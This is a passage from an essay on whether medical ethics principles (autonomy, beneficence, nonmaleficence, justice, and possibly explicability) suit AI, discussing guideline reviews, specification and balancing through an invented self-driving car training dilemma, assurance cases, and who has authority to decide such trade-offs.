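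Other reviewers have rarely arrived at the four medical principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares the main principles in ten reviews of guidelines and studies. Only AI4People arrived at the four plus explicability. Fairness or justice was among the main principles in nine of the ten reviews and privacy in eight, but beneficence appeared by that name in only two. The reviews cover many of the same documents, so their results are not independent, but they do show that people who read the guidelines without starting from medicine do not usually arrive at the medical list.

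The frequency of a principle in published documents doesn't show that it is right for AI. The counts reflect what organisations chose to publish, and Corrêa and colleagues found that companies favoured reliability most, governments transparency, and civil society groups fairness. Companies have commercial reasons to promise reliable products anyway. The most common principles also change over time. Transparency was not among the top ten in documents from 2014, but it was the leading concern by 2018. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that organisations may prefer to focus on problems they have some idea how to solve. Researchers already had techniques for making models easier to interpret, but had much less to offer on truthfulness or workers' rights.

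South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 4.5 per cent of the 200 documents, and Corrêa and colleagues searched in only a few languages. A larger and more varied sample might have produced a different ranking.

### From a patient's consent to human control

AI guidelines that include autonomy often use the word in a sense a doctor would not expect. AI4People's principle of autonomy protects the choice of what to delegate to machines, rather than a patient's consent to treatment. Corrêa and colleagues define the corresponding principle as preserving human decision-making when people interact with AI, and they also include democratic rights and the technological self-sufficiency of states under it. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents connected autonomy with consent, but some used it to mean freedom from surveillance or the freedom to use whichever platform one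 prefers.

Some of this is reasonable specification. A person who lets software choose her news, her route to work and her holiday has handed over a good deal of her life, though no single choice resembles surgery. A rule requiring her consent to each decision would not help her much.

However, human control and informed consent can protect different people. Suppose a hospital uses a program that recommends when to discharge patients. A doctor can overrule it, but the patient may not know that it exists. Similarly, a bank can let its loan officers overrule the software while giving applicants no say. An organisation could therefore satisfy every demand for human oversight and still ignore the autonomy of the people its decisions affect, so anyone who adopts "autonomy" for AI should say whose autonomy they mean.

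*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025) discusses a case in which two senses of autonomy conflict in the same person. Humanoid care robots might let older people stay in their own homes for longer, which serves autonomy in the sense of continuing the life one has chosen. But developers give the robots human features partly so that people will trust and obey them, and a lonely man with dementia may come to believe that the robot cares about him. He then lacks the true information he would need to consent to its care. If somebody keeps reminding him that it is a machine, he may stop cooperating with it and have to move into a nursing home.

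Tamir concludes that no existing framework, including bioethics, deals adequately with such robots, and proposes a new "ethics of techno-care". Its elements include autonomy, privacy, transparency, responsibility and keeping deception to the minimum necessary.

The case is difficult, but it is weaker evidence against the medical list than Tamir suggests. Nurses who look after people with dementia already have to decide whether to correct a comforting false belief. Most of Tamir's new elements look like familiar principles made specific to robots. But the case does show that a robot's designers cannot determine from the word "autonomy" which of its senses should prevail.

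### Whether explicability is a fifth principle

Adams illustrates the problem of opaque software with a hypothetical program that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. He adapts it from a model that researchers have often discussed. The program has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk. This was true in its data, but only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the program to decide whom to admit would send patients with asthma home.

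Anyone who knows about lungs could spot this mistake and have the model retrained. Adams is more worried about the mistakes that nobody spots. He thinks a doctor who used the model knowing that it might contain such mistakes would be acting irresponsibly, even if no patient had yet suffered.

Critics agree that the doctor should not use the program. They deny that it takes a fifth principle to explain why. Adams reports the argument of Frank Ursin and colleagues, who considered AI in radiology and derived the need for explanation from each of the four:

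- Nonmaleficence and beneficence require doctors and developers to make software that people can check, because checking prevents harm.
- Respect for autonomy requires an honest conversation in which patients come to understand their situation and how the doctor assessed it.
- Justice requires that patients be able to understand and appeal against decisions about their care.

João Cortese and colleagues argue that a moral principle is a general norm about final ends. If explicability matters only when it serves one of the other principles, it is a condition for fulfilling them and not a principle itself. Beauchamp seems to agree, since he once wrote that he and Childress use "principles" for the most general standards of conduct.

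Adams replies that principlism did not always work this way. In its earlier form, the principles were useful because they lay between moral theory and practice. A utilitarian and a Kantian could accept the same principle for different reasons and then agree about a patient. Explicability can have this kind of support because, Adams argues, under every plausible moral theory professionals have to understand their tools before they can be responsible for the results. He also has a precedent in Joseph DeMarco's 2005 proposal to add a "mutuality principle" to the four, under which people should look for ways to make basic moral values support one another before sacrificing any of them. Like explicability, that principle is about the other four, and DeMarco held that it cannot be derived from them.

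The precedent is not very strong, because a critic who rejects explicability can reject mutuality for the same reason. Agreement between moral theories also proves less than Adams needs, because theories can agree on a requirement without making it a fifth principle of ethics. For example, they may well agree that an engineer should test a bridge before people drive over it.

Adams then considers whether ordinary doctors violate the principle of explicability, since they often act on hunches they cannot explain. If they do, the principle is absurdly broad, and if they don't, it holds AI to a double standard. He answers that we can often explain a doctor's hunch even when she cannot, by studying her training and the norms of her profession. People also make choices when they build AI, such as how to label its data, but Adams does not think its outputs are reliably connected to social norms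 of this kind. His answer seems right about many clinical habits. It is less convincing about a surgeon's feeling that a particular patient looks wrong, which may be no easier to trace to a norm than a model's output.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to classify explicability as a principle or a rule. Both sides would keep the pneumonia program out of the hospital. They could disagree about an opaque program that had predicted deaths better than any explicable rival in many careful trials. If explicability had weight of its own, the program's opacity would still count against it after doctors had dealt with every worry about harm, consent and fairness. But Adams calls explicability subordinate to the other four principles, so he might not give it that weight. If it has no weight of its own, critics can treat it as an important rule, as Beauchamp and Childress treat confidentiality,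 and lose almost nothing.

The case for a separate principle that somebody must be able to explain the system and answer for it is stronger outside medicine. The critics' derivation of this principle relies partly on conversations that doctors already have a duty to hold with patients. A bank has no comparable relationship with the people it turns down, and many users never meet anyone from the company whose software affects them. In these cases the principle fills a practical gap, even if philosophers can derive it from something else. Michele Loi and colleagues would go further and add control, transparency and accountability as separate principles. Their list at least makes it harder for a company to claim that a technical explanation of its model also takes care of accountability.

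### Two attempts to sort the problems of healthcare AI

If the four principles are adequate for AI in any field, they should be adequate in health care. In *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025) screened 10,107 articles and kept 227 that discussed the ethical implications of health care AI for patients. They sorted the concerns in these articles under the four principles and 29 narrower issues, and every concern fitted. The principles came up about equally often, with nonmaleficence in 148 articles, beneficence and justice in 136 each, and respect for autonomy in 130. They conclude that the four principles can provide a foundation for governing AI in health care.

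The method made this result likely because the researchers began with four codes, one for each principle. They allowed new issues to emerge, but these became subdivisions of the four. They also included only concerns about patients, so an article about hospital clerks losing their jobs to software would not have qualified.

They also compared their themes with general lists of principles for responsible AI. Two themes they had placed under beneficence had no counterpart there: the patient's experience and relationship with the clinician, and the human side of care, including empathy and emotional support. Someone who replaced the medical principles with a list about privacy, transparency and accountability might therefore overlook the harm if a chatbot protected its users' privacy but made them lonelier.

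In *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, Ko and Cho (2026) examined 18 reviews of AI for dementia. They first sorted the ethical concerns under four values from UNESCO's recommendation on AI, one of which is the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems, and then tried to match each concern to a medical principle. Most of them fitted, but environmental well-being and intellectual property did not. Ko and Cho suggest that their result may differ from that of Gorelik and colleagues because the UNESCO values extend beyond human concerns.

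The few exceptions were the environment, which two of the 18 reviews discussed, and intellectual property, which one mentioned. Ko and Cho rated eight of the reviews as methodologically weak. Others have placed the environment under the medical principles. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) lists environmental well-being under beneficence. *tachAId*, a paper about a tool for designing AI systems, puts benefits to the planet under beneficence and harm to the environment under nonmaleficence. Gorelik and colleagues mention the energy that large models use because global warming may eventually affect patients' health. Intellectual property could go under justice, since most people think it unfair to take someone's work without permission.

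Whether a concern fits a principle depends heavily on who sorts it. Gorelik and colleagues put human oversight under nonmaleficence, while many AI guidelines connect it with autonomy. Gorelik and colleagues also put accountability under justice, whereas AI4People puts it under explicability. Even within Ko and Cho's paper, the table lists informed consent under nonmaleficence alone, but the text connects it with respect for autonomy, where most doctors would look for it.

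A successful mapping is therefore weak evidence that the list is adequate, just as fitting 47 principles under AI4People's five headings was weak evidence of agreement. The articles would also fit under other headings, and one could probably sort all 227 under "respect" and "care".

A stricter mapping would need a rule for when an idea does not fit. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, added a heading when an idea came up more than ten times and they could not fit it into an existing category without redefining that category. Researchers could also have separate teams sort the same problems independently, to test whether the categories have a reasonably definite meaning. If the teams did not usually choose the same principle, a developer who found a problem under "justice" could not assume that her colleagues would look for it there. Gorelik and colleagues reported 93 per cent agreement between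 two people on which articles to include, but gave no such figure for which principle a problem belonged to.

The elasticity of the principles may not matter much when someone has already noticed a problem and only has to decide which principle it falls under. But people also use such lists to notice problems, and for that purpose a principle has to bring the right things to mind. Privacy was the most common single issue in the 227 articles, appearing in 107 of them. Doctors don't need a separate principle to remember it, because their profession has had confidentiality rules for centuries. A programmer who reads "do no harm" may think of crashes and injuries but not of who can see the users' data. A list for software should therefore probably name privacy, even though nonmaleficence already covers it.

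## Whether the principles can be made specific enough for engineering decisions

A developer who has the right principles still has to work out what "do no harm" implies for a decision about training data or the speed of a car. Bioethicists were arguing about how to do this long before anyone applied the principles to AI.

### Names for topics

The best-known criticism dates from 1990, when Clouser and Gert coined the term "principlism" as a reproach. They called the four principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters" (quoted in Heuser, Steil and Salloch, *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, 2025). On this view, a hospital committee can use "justice" as a reminder to consider who gets what, but can't use it to determine who should.

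*Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) sets out Clouser and Gert's reasoning, which they later developed with Charles Culver. Mill's principle of utility is shorthand for a moral theory, so someone who is unsure what the principle requires can consult the theory. Beauchamp and Childress took an emphasis on consequences from Mill, autonomy from Kant and justice from John Rawls, but did not adopt the theories themselves. When two of their principles conflict, a doctor has no underlying theory to consult and may choose the principle she prefers. Clouser, Gert and Culver conclude that the principles offer guidance only when people do not need it.

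Beauchamp answered in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994). He agreed that principles help to sort and label moral concerns, but thought that they also guide conduct, often without more specific rules when obligations don't conflict. For example, a team that discovers its app is leaking patients' addresses can tell without a moral theory that it should stop the leak. He also rejected the demand for a single unified theory, because no system of rules or principles could anticipate every conflict.

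Gert's theory supports Beauchamp on this last point, since it leaves some disputes to a vote. A developer who replaced the four principles with Gert's ten rules could still face a choice that the rules don't settle. But the charge seems right about a bare list of principles, and Beauchamp hardly disputed that. He said that he and Childress had insisted since their first edition that health care ethics also needs specific rules.

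### Richardson's specification

In the same year as Clouser and Gert's article, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a way of getting from principles to such rules, which Beauchamp and Childress later adopted. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, gives his definition. One norm specifies another if it meets three conditions:

- Whatever fully satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one.
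- The new norm adds substantive clauses rather than simply making an exception.
- These clauses are relevant to the old norm.

Furlan's example is a rule that doctors should respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives once they become incompetent. An advance directive records which treatments a patient would want. A doctor who follows it respects the patient's autonomy, and the rule gives her much more guidance than the principle does.

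Beauchamp shows how specification can resolve a conflict between duties. A physician who also does research owes her current patients the best care and future patients new knowledge. A hospital could forbid physicians to do research on their own patients. If that prevented too much useful research, it could instead let them do both, provided they told patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. The second rule creates a new duty of disclosure, which is why Beauchamp calls such rules inventions. A company that tests new versions of a tutoring app on paying customers also has two roles and could adopt a similar disclosure rule.

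Ferdman and Ratti think AI ethics has largely neglected this technique. Critics complain that AI principles give no guidance when they conflict, and Ferdman and Ratti reply that AI ethics uses "a rather impoverished version of traditional principlism". They think people in AI ethics have implicitly tried either to deduce decisions from principles or to rely on intuition about each situation. Deduction fails because people interpret the principles differently, and intuition leaves the reasons for a decision unstated. Neither method resolves conflicts between principles.

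This seems fair as a criticism of many guidelines. But it would excuse the principles only if the missing techniques worked, and critics of principlism in medicine doubt that they do. Annoni reports that Clouser, Gert and Culver object that different hospitals and professions will specify the same principle differently, so nobody can know what "respect for autonomy" requires in general. They also find no impartial procedure for telling a good specification from a bad one. Two committees could therefore specify the same principles, reach opposite conclusions and each claim to have reasoned correctly.

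### Two plans for training a self-driving car

The following case is invented, although Ferdman and Ratti suggest a similar dilemma for engineering students. A company can afford only one of two training plans for its self-driving car. Plan A concentrates on reducing accidents overall. Plan B spends more on recognising members of a group whom the car's cameras often fail to detect. In the city where the company will operate, 100,000 people regularly go on foot, and 20 per cent of them belong to this group. The engineers expect the following results each year:

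| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians injured | 70 | 78 |
| Injured in the group (20,000 people) | 25 | 17 |
| Injured outside the group (80,000 people) | 45 | 61 |
| Risk in the group, per thousand people | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Risk outside the group, per thousand people | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Group's risk relative to others | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Plan B would thus mean eight fewer injuries in the group and sixteen more outside it. Everyone at the company accepts both nonmaleficence and justice. One might expect nonmaleficence to favour A, because fewer people get hurt, and justice to favour B, because the risks are more equal. But the company could specify each principle in at least two ways:

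| Principle | Specified rule | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | Choose the plan that will injure the fewest pedestrians. | A |
| Nonmaleficence | Do not expose any group of pedestrians to a yearly risk of injury above one in a thousand. | B |
| Justice | Give every injury the same weight, whoever suffers it. | A |
| Justice | Keep each group's risk below 1.25 times the risk to other pedestrians. | B |

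All four rules seem reasonable at first sight, and the company could cite either principle for either plan. Clouser, Gert and Culver predicted roughly this. They thought specification was better suited to justifying a decision afterwards than to guiding it. A manager who preferred A because it was cheaper could adopt the first and third rules, then claim that both principles required A.

Two of the rules also contain numbers that do not come from the principles. If the company set the limit on risk at 1.5 in a thousand, both plans would pass, and at 0.8 in a thousand both would fail. A doctor can often leave such a limit vague and use her judgment with each patient, but engineers usually have to choose a figure, or a training plan that implies one, before the car goes on the road.

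It is also doubtful whether the first rule specifies "do no harm". On Richardson's definition, whatever satisfies the rule should also satisfy the principle, but a company could follow the rule and still injure 70 people. The company could avoid this problem by starting from a principle against *unjustified* harm, but it would then have to decide which injuries are justified, and that is the question it wanted the principle to answer.

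Still, the company does not have to accept every proposed rule. Beauchamp would test the rules by reflective equilibrium, comparing them with confident judgments about cases and with one another. Suppose an engineer suggests plan C, which keeps plan A's training but makes the car drive more slowly wherever it has trouble recognising the group. She expects 62 injuries, 17 in the group and 45 outside it. Nobody would be at greater risk than under either of the other plans. Yet the group's risk would be about 1.5 times that of other pedestrians, so the second justice rule would rule out C and allow B, even though sixteen more people outside the group would be hurt under B and the group would be no safer.

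Hardly anyone would accept that result. The company should change the rule, perhaps to require making the most endangered group as safe as possible. The new rule still favours B over A but no longer excludes C. So specification is not arbitrary, because a plausible rule can fail when people apply it to a new case. But this test does not obviously eliminate the rule of fewest injuries or the limit on individual risk, which still lead to different choices between A and B.

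### Conditions for balancing

When specification leaves a conflict, Beauchamp and Childress turn to balancing. They responded to the complaint that balancing is mere intuition by listing conditions that anyone who overrides a principle must meet. The 1994 edition of their book had five conditions, and a later version, which *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* summarises, has six:

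1. There are better reasons for acting on the overriding principle than on the one it overrides.
2. The purpose of overriding the principle has a realistic chance of success.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the purpose.
5. The people who decide minimise its negative effects.
6. They treat everyone affected impartially.

Suppose the company wants to override the rule of fewest injuries and choose plan B to protect the group. The second condition requires it to check its forecast. With numbers this small, injuries under the same plan could easily differ by eight from one year to the next by chance alone, so the company would need a great many simulations or a long record of driving before it could rely on the estimates.

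Under the third condition, the company should choose plan C over A and B if it can accept slower journeys. This condition may be more useful to engineers than to doctors, since engineers can often design another option, whereas the hospital in Brussels could not make a second liver.

Under the fourth condition, the company should ask whether B goes further than necessary. If the purpose is to bring the group's risk below one in a thousand, a plan that left 19 injuries in the group would be enough, and might add fewer injuries outside the group than B would. The fifth condition is a reason to track where injuries increase after the launch and to restrict the car in those places. The sixth forbids the company from favouring pedestrians who resemble its customers.

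But if slower driving doesn't help and no intermediate plan works, the company has to choose between A and B. Only the first condition concerns which principle matters more. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, objects that this condition begs the question, since it requires better reasons but doesn't specify what makes them better. He thinks the next four only help people find the course of action that infringes their norms least, and give no reason to prefer one norm to the other once a conflict is unavoidable.

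Tomlinson supports this with decisions from Beauchamp and Childress's own book. In one case, a patient who has tested positive for HIV does not want to know the result, and his ignorance may endanger his sexual partners. Beauchamp and Childress conclude in a single sentence that the possible consequences justify telling him. Tomlinson objects that they give no reason why these consequences outweigh the patient's wishes, so they have no argument to offer somebody with a different intuition. He does not say that their conclusion is wrong.

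He seems to be right about the choice between A and B. Meeting the second to fifth conditions would not show whether preventing eight injuries in the group is worth causing sixteen elsewhere. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specification and balancing both need a theory of what is good and bad for people, and attributes the difficulty to the lack of one. The paper is about bioethics, but the point applies here too. The figures give every injury equal weight, so a company comparing sixteen sprained wrists with eight broken hips would have to decide how bad each injury is.

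However, the conditions may still be enough for many real decisions. Tomlinson's other example is compulsory HIV testing before marriage, which several American states once required. Beauchamp and Childress opposed it because it found few cases that voluntary testing would miss, and because counselling and voluntary tests could protect partners better. They never had to decide how much autonomy was worth giving up for public health. If companies often face conflicts of this kind, they could make considerable progress just by looking harder for options that avoid the trade-off.

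The remaining judgments are more troubling in engineering than in medicine, because each one covers so many people. An oncologist can judge differently for each patient, but a company that chooses plan B applies the same balance to 100,000 pedestrians.

### A bank login and a robo-taxi

In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Conrad Sanderson and colleagues recommend the six conditions to developers as one of five approaches to conflicts between AI principles. The crudest approach is to pick whichever principle seems most important and ignore the rest. Another scores each possible design on several criteria, multiplies the scores by weights and chooses the highest total. This method is less precise than it looks because somebody has to choose the weights, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that a quality such as egalitarianism is hard to express as a number.

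A third approach is to diagram the trade-offs, as in the example of a bank that identifies customers by their voices. Adding pictures of customers' faces would raise accuracy by 10 per cent but reduce privacy. Replacing an older statistical model with a deep neural network would add another 5 per cent but make the system harder to explain. A diagram of these effects lets everyone see what the bank would gain and lose, but not whether it should make the exchange. The balancing conditions would add useful questions, such as whether the bank could give customers a small security device instead and, if not, whether it could delete the pictures after checking them.

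Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this method. They suggest that developers could justify giving one principle priority by appealing to the greatest total benefit, or to the greatest benefit for the people who are worst off. In the pedestrian case, a team using the first standard would choose plan A, assuming the injuries are equally serious, and a team using the second would choose plan B. Both could sincerely claim to have met all six conditions. Sanderson and colleagues want developers to document and justify their trade-offs, which would at least show outsiders what the disagreement is about.

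*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assurance case, a method engineers already use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers divide a main claim into narrower claims and attach evidence to each, so that a critic can see which step is weak. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted such cases after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, and regulators in aviation, defence and health care often require them before approving a system.

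Porter and colleagues replace the claim that a system is safe with the claim that it is ethically acceptable. They put four narrower claims below this one, one for each of the medical principles, with transparency in a supporting role. They apply this template to a robo-taxi service in a city centre. The service is hypothetical, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it improves a company's decisions.

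For a real robo-taxi, the estimated injuries would be evidence for the claims about nonmaleficence and justice. Anyone who examined the case could ask why the company had reported only the total, or whether it had considered slower driving. This is specification in a form that engineers know how to write and regulators know how to question. People would still have to make the difficult judgments. Porter and colleagues say that the risks should be "equitable", and the company would have to decide whether that means equal risks or equal weight for every injury. They do not intend anyone to apply the template mechanically or to automate it.

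The definition of ethical acceptability may settle more than the principles do. A use is acceptable if none of the people affected could reasonably object to it. On one natural interpretation, we should compare how much each person stands to lose. Choosing plan A over plan B adds 0.4 in a thousand to the yearly risk of each member of the group, while choosing B over A adds only 0.2 in a thousand to everyone else's. Each member of the group therefore has the stronger objection, which favours plan B even though more people would be hurt under it.

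This would be the kind of guidance that Clouser and Gert thought the four principles could not give. But it comes from the idea of a social contract, and someone who thinks the number of injuries is what matters will reject it. So the company can get a definite answer by adding a moral theory to the principles, as Clouser and Gert would expect, but it then loses the agreement of people who hold a different theory. Beauchamp and Childress left the theories out partly to avoid that.

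### Agreement on a principle and agreement on a rule

Mittelstadt warns that each step from a principle to a working rule needs its own justification, and this is true in the pedestrian case. Everyone at the company accepts nonmaleficence, but their agreement justifies neither the rule of fewest injuries nor the limit on individual risk, and it wouldn't even if every government in the world had signed the principle too. Any support the agreement gave one rule would apply equally to the other, and the company can't follow both.

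Such rules may still be justified, and it may be possible to show that they are. The comparison with plan C gave the company a good reason to reject one version of justice. Facts can also count against a rule. For instance, a rule that required the car to treat the group differently would be useless if the car could not reliably identify the group's members.

This problem is not specific to AI. The Belmont commissioners agreed on respect for persons but still had to argue separately for their standard of disclosure. *Toward a Global Bioethics* (Annoni, 2025) presents the problem as a general consequence of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, in which two conflicting specifications can both be legitimate as long as they are compatible with the common morality.

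Annoni also finds a trade-off. Rules detailed enough to guide doctors draw on the values of a particular culture or profession, so people elsewhere can reasonably reject them, while principles vague enough for everyone to accept give little help with a patient. He thinks Beauchamp and Childress's book, at nearly five hundred pages, is already too specific to serve the whole world. Whittlestone and colleagues see much the same trade-off in AI guidelines.

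### Who may decide for the pedestrians

If several specifications are legitimate, somebody has to choose one. In his 1994 paper, Beauchamp mentions that, besides specifying and balancing principles, people can resolve conflicts by following a procedure or giving somebody authority. He thinks principles should determine which procedure or authority is appropriate. That seems sensible, but in the pedestrian case the company has not shown that it is the appropriate authority. A patient can refuse an operation, but a pedestrian who never bought the car can avoid its risks only by staying at home.

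Medicine has not fully solved this problem either. In 2022 the World Medical Association, which represents more than ten million doctors, unanimously adopted a new international code of ethics after four years of work. Annoni finds the agreement remarkable, given how much the doctors' cultures and religions differ, but he denies that it gives the code authority over everyone it affects. The association consulted outsiders, but only its own members voted. Annoni relies on the bioethicist Robert Veatch's 1979 argument that a profession may decide by itself how its members should treat one another, but that patients and society should have a say in the rules for treating patients because those rules concern them too.

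The argument applies at least as strongly to engineers. If the car makers agreed among themselves to adopt plan A, even a sincere and well-informed agreement would not give pedestrians a reason to accept the result. A company that employs ethicists and practises value-conscious design would still be deciding for people who had no part in the decision.

Ferdman and Ratti treat this as a political question rather than a moral one. On one of the two views of politics they discuss, politics concerns what we ought to do when we disagree about morality, which itself concerns what we ought to do. They want engineering students to ask what entitles engineers to redistribute the risks of travelling through a city. An expert panel or a democratic vote might authorise the engineers' choice, or the company might have to justify it with reasons that people of different moral outlooks could accept. Ferdman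 and Ratti also mention a proposal to let passengers, or even pedestrians, set some of the car's driving parameters.

Each of these has difficulties. Passengers have an interest in arriving quickly, but pedestrians bear most of the resulting danger. A vote among the pedestrians could be worse. Four-fifths of them are outside the group and are safer under plan A. If all pedestrians voted for their own safety, A would win by 80 per cent to 20, and the group would continue to bear more than twice the risk. The group would have good reason to complain even though the votes were counted fairly. A vote therefore needs limits, such as a law against discrimination, and people will have to specify those limits too.

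Public health officials have long had to decide how to spend limited money on large populations without being able to ask each person for consent. In 2021 the philosopher Rune Nyrup suggested that people who work on digital health should learn from public health ethics as well as from the ethics of treating individual patients. He drew on an approach called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for deciding which treatments to fund. It aims for a procedure that people can accept as legitimate even when they dislike the outcome. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and let people challenge decisions and get them revised. Somebody must also enforce these requirements.

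The car company could do much of this by publishing the figures for all three plans, explaining why it chose one, and letting residents contest the choice when new data arrived. The procedure would make it hard for the company to use the word "safety" to avoid explaining its choice, or to choose a rule because it was cheap, but it would not determine whether A or B was right. The weak point is the idea of a relevant reason. Some fair-minded people will think the group's history of disadvantage is relevant to who should bear the risk, and others will think only the number of injuries is relevant.

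It might be practical for a legislature or city council to set public limits on the total number of injuries and on the risk to any group, and for engineers to choose a design within those limits. Engineers know far more than councillors about cameras, but they have no special knowledge of how many injuries a city should accept for a fairer distribution of risk.

This works less well for a chatbot used in a hundred countries, because no legislature represents all its users. The company could follow each country's rules, and Annoni might well approve, since he allows for several legitimate specifications. But he allows only those compatible with the common morality. If a government required the chatbot to report users who asked about contraception, the company would have to decide whether that government had specified a principle or violated it.

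## Whether principles change what doctors and engineers do

Even a specific rule chosen by the right people will not protect pedestrians if the engineers who build the car ignore it. Mittelstadt doubted that principles would influence developers as they had influenced doctors, partly because developers had no established professional culture. In 2022 Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, argued instead that the lack of a professional culture in AI development is a reason to promote principles, because they help to create one.

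### Seger's defence of principles

Seger thinks principles have two functions, one of which is to serve as a starting point for more specific rules. She accepts that developing these rules is hard, because someone has to define each principle, find the situations where it matters, write guidance for them and arrange enforcement, and people can object at every step.

Seger thinks critics overlook the other function of principles, which is to shape how members of a profession think. "Do no harm" gives a medical student no procedure to follow, and she presumably had no plans to harm anyone, but if her teachers and colleagues keep appealing to it, it may influence which problems she notices and which treatments she considers. Seger expects principles to influence developers in a similar way. A team that talks only about efficiency will probably design a diagnostic program differently from one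 that also discusses whom the program might leave out. Once most of a profession accepts a principle, social pressure adds to its influence, since a doctor who openly disregarded it would risk her colleagues' contempt.

Some principles are less obvious than "do no harm" when first proposed. Seger's example is respect for autonomy. Before the modern principles, she says, "doctor knows best" better described how doctors thought. She believes that introducing a new principle, however broad, can help start a change of culture. Fairness and transparency might then help change the culture of AI companies, which mainly value efficiency, optimisation and scale, as respect for autonomy helped change the culture of medicine.

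She gives two reasons why culture matters even where there are laws. Rules cannot cover every decision, and in an emergency there may be no time to look them up. People also follow a rule more willingly if they believe in its purpose. The law can make a doctor obtain consent before an operation, but a doctor who thinks he knows best will get the signature and move on, while one who respects autonomy will check that the patient has understood.

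On this account, the number of principles and their exact definitions hardly matter as long as people keep discussing them. The dispute over whether explicability should be a fifth principle would then be largely irrelevant to how people act. I doubt that definitions matter so little, because two teams could discuss fairness every week, mean different things by it, and each feel that it had dealt with the subject.

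Seger does not think principles are enough, and she shares the worry about "ethics washing", in which companies profess principles to look ethical but change nothing. She recommends regulation supported by principles, which is close to Mittelstadt's advice. They differ mainly about cause and effect. Mittelstadt thinks principles influenced doctors because medicine already had a culture and institutions that could absorb them, while Seger thinks principles can help build the culture. Both could be true in medicine, where teachers can repeat the principles to every new doctor in medical school. But no single kind of school trains developers, so Seger's argument works only if developers encounter the principles some other way, often enough to form habits.

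### What changed medicine first

The history of medicine fits poorly with Seger's example. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, by Jaana Hallamaa and Taina Kalliokoski of the University of Helsinki, attributes the decline of medical paternalism to several developments after the Second World War. The crimes of Nazi doctors convinced people that researchers must obtain informed consent. Education and living standards improved, and more people expected equal treatment and good medical care. New technology raised questions that the traditional relationship between doctor and patient could not settle. Most of this happened well before Beauchamp and Childress published their four principles in 1979.

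By then doctors had also changed their minds about withholding cancer diagnoses from patients, one of the clearest cases of "doctor knows best". In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about nine in ten of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer.

In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues published a similar survey of doctors in Rochester, New York, in which 97 per cent preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Respect for autonomy may not explain the whole change, because the hospitals were different and better treatments had made the news less hopeless. The change also came too early to be an effect of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which was first published in 1979.

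Seger could reply that respect for autonomy is older than the book, and that judges, patients and reformers had for years been appealing to people's right to decide. This is plausible, but it would mean that the principle spread through scandals, lawsuits and public argument, and that the published list came late. AI principles, by contrast, mostly started as published lists. The medical list may still have consolidated the change by giving teachers something to teach, although nobody can say how much it added.

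Medicine's later success is also open to question. Researchers now have to submit their projects to ethical review, at least nominally, which is a real change since Tuskegee. However, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski report that Carl Elliott and other critics worry that bioethics has become bureaucratic. Bioethicists work for hospitals, drug companies and commercial review boards, and may come to suggest small improvements to a system they ought to oppose. The ethicists Ratti wants inside technology companies would face the same pressure.

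### Doctors, students and the four principles

In Aeon's *Savage care* (2026), a hospital doctor writes that neat ethical principles have "nothing to say" to doctors faced with the brutal compromises of hospital life. This is one doctor's account, and the principles may still influence doctors indirectly, through consent procedures and hospital policies, as Mittelstadt describes.

In *The four principles*, the study that Christen and colleagues cite, Page (2012) tried to measure whether people use the principles. She added confidentiality and truth-telling to the four principles, then asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia to compare all six in pairs and say how strongly they preferred one to the other. From the 15 comparisons, she calculated how much weight each student gave each principle. Nonmaleficence had the highest average weight, 0.25, and the others had between 0.12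 and 0.16.

The students also judged four medical cases, such as a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses, and said whether they would act the same way. The weights they gave the principles did not predict their answers. In a case that set a doctor's right to confidentiality against possible harm to his patients, the weight students gave confidentiality had a correlation of only 0.07 with their judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the weight they gave nonmaleficence had a correlation of 0.01. Page concludes that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly when making decisions.

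One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that the students' comparisons were inconsistent. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random answers, they averaged about 0.3, above the usual limit of 0.1. Leaving out the most inconsistent students did not change the average weights, but each student's weights could still be mostly noise, and noisy weights could hardly predict anything.

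Second, Beauchamp and Childress would not expect a general ranking to predict judgments. They think the weight of a prima facie principle depends on the case, so a student could usually care most about avoiding harm and still put a dying patient's wishes first. Page allows for this when she suggests that the details of a case may "re-weight" the principles. She cites a study in which 45 per cent of Israeli social workers ranked the protection of life highest, but the social workers changed the order of their principles from case to case. Her results count against the view that people apply a fixed ranking, but few principlists hold that view.

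In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) worked in the other direction, inferring physicians' priorities from their decisions. They gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against his will or discharge him. The researchers had labelled each option in advance as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of the four principles, but the physicians did not see the labels. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate which weights on the principles best explained the physicians' choices.

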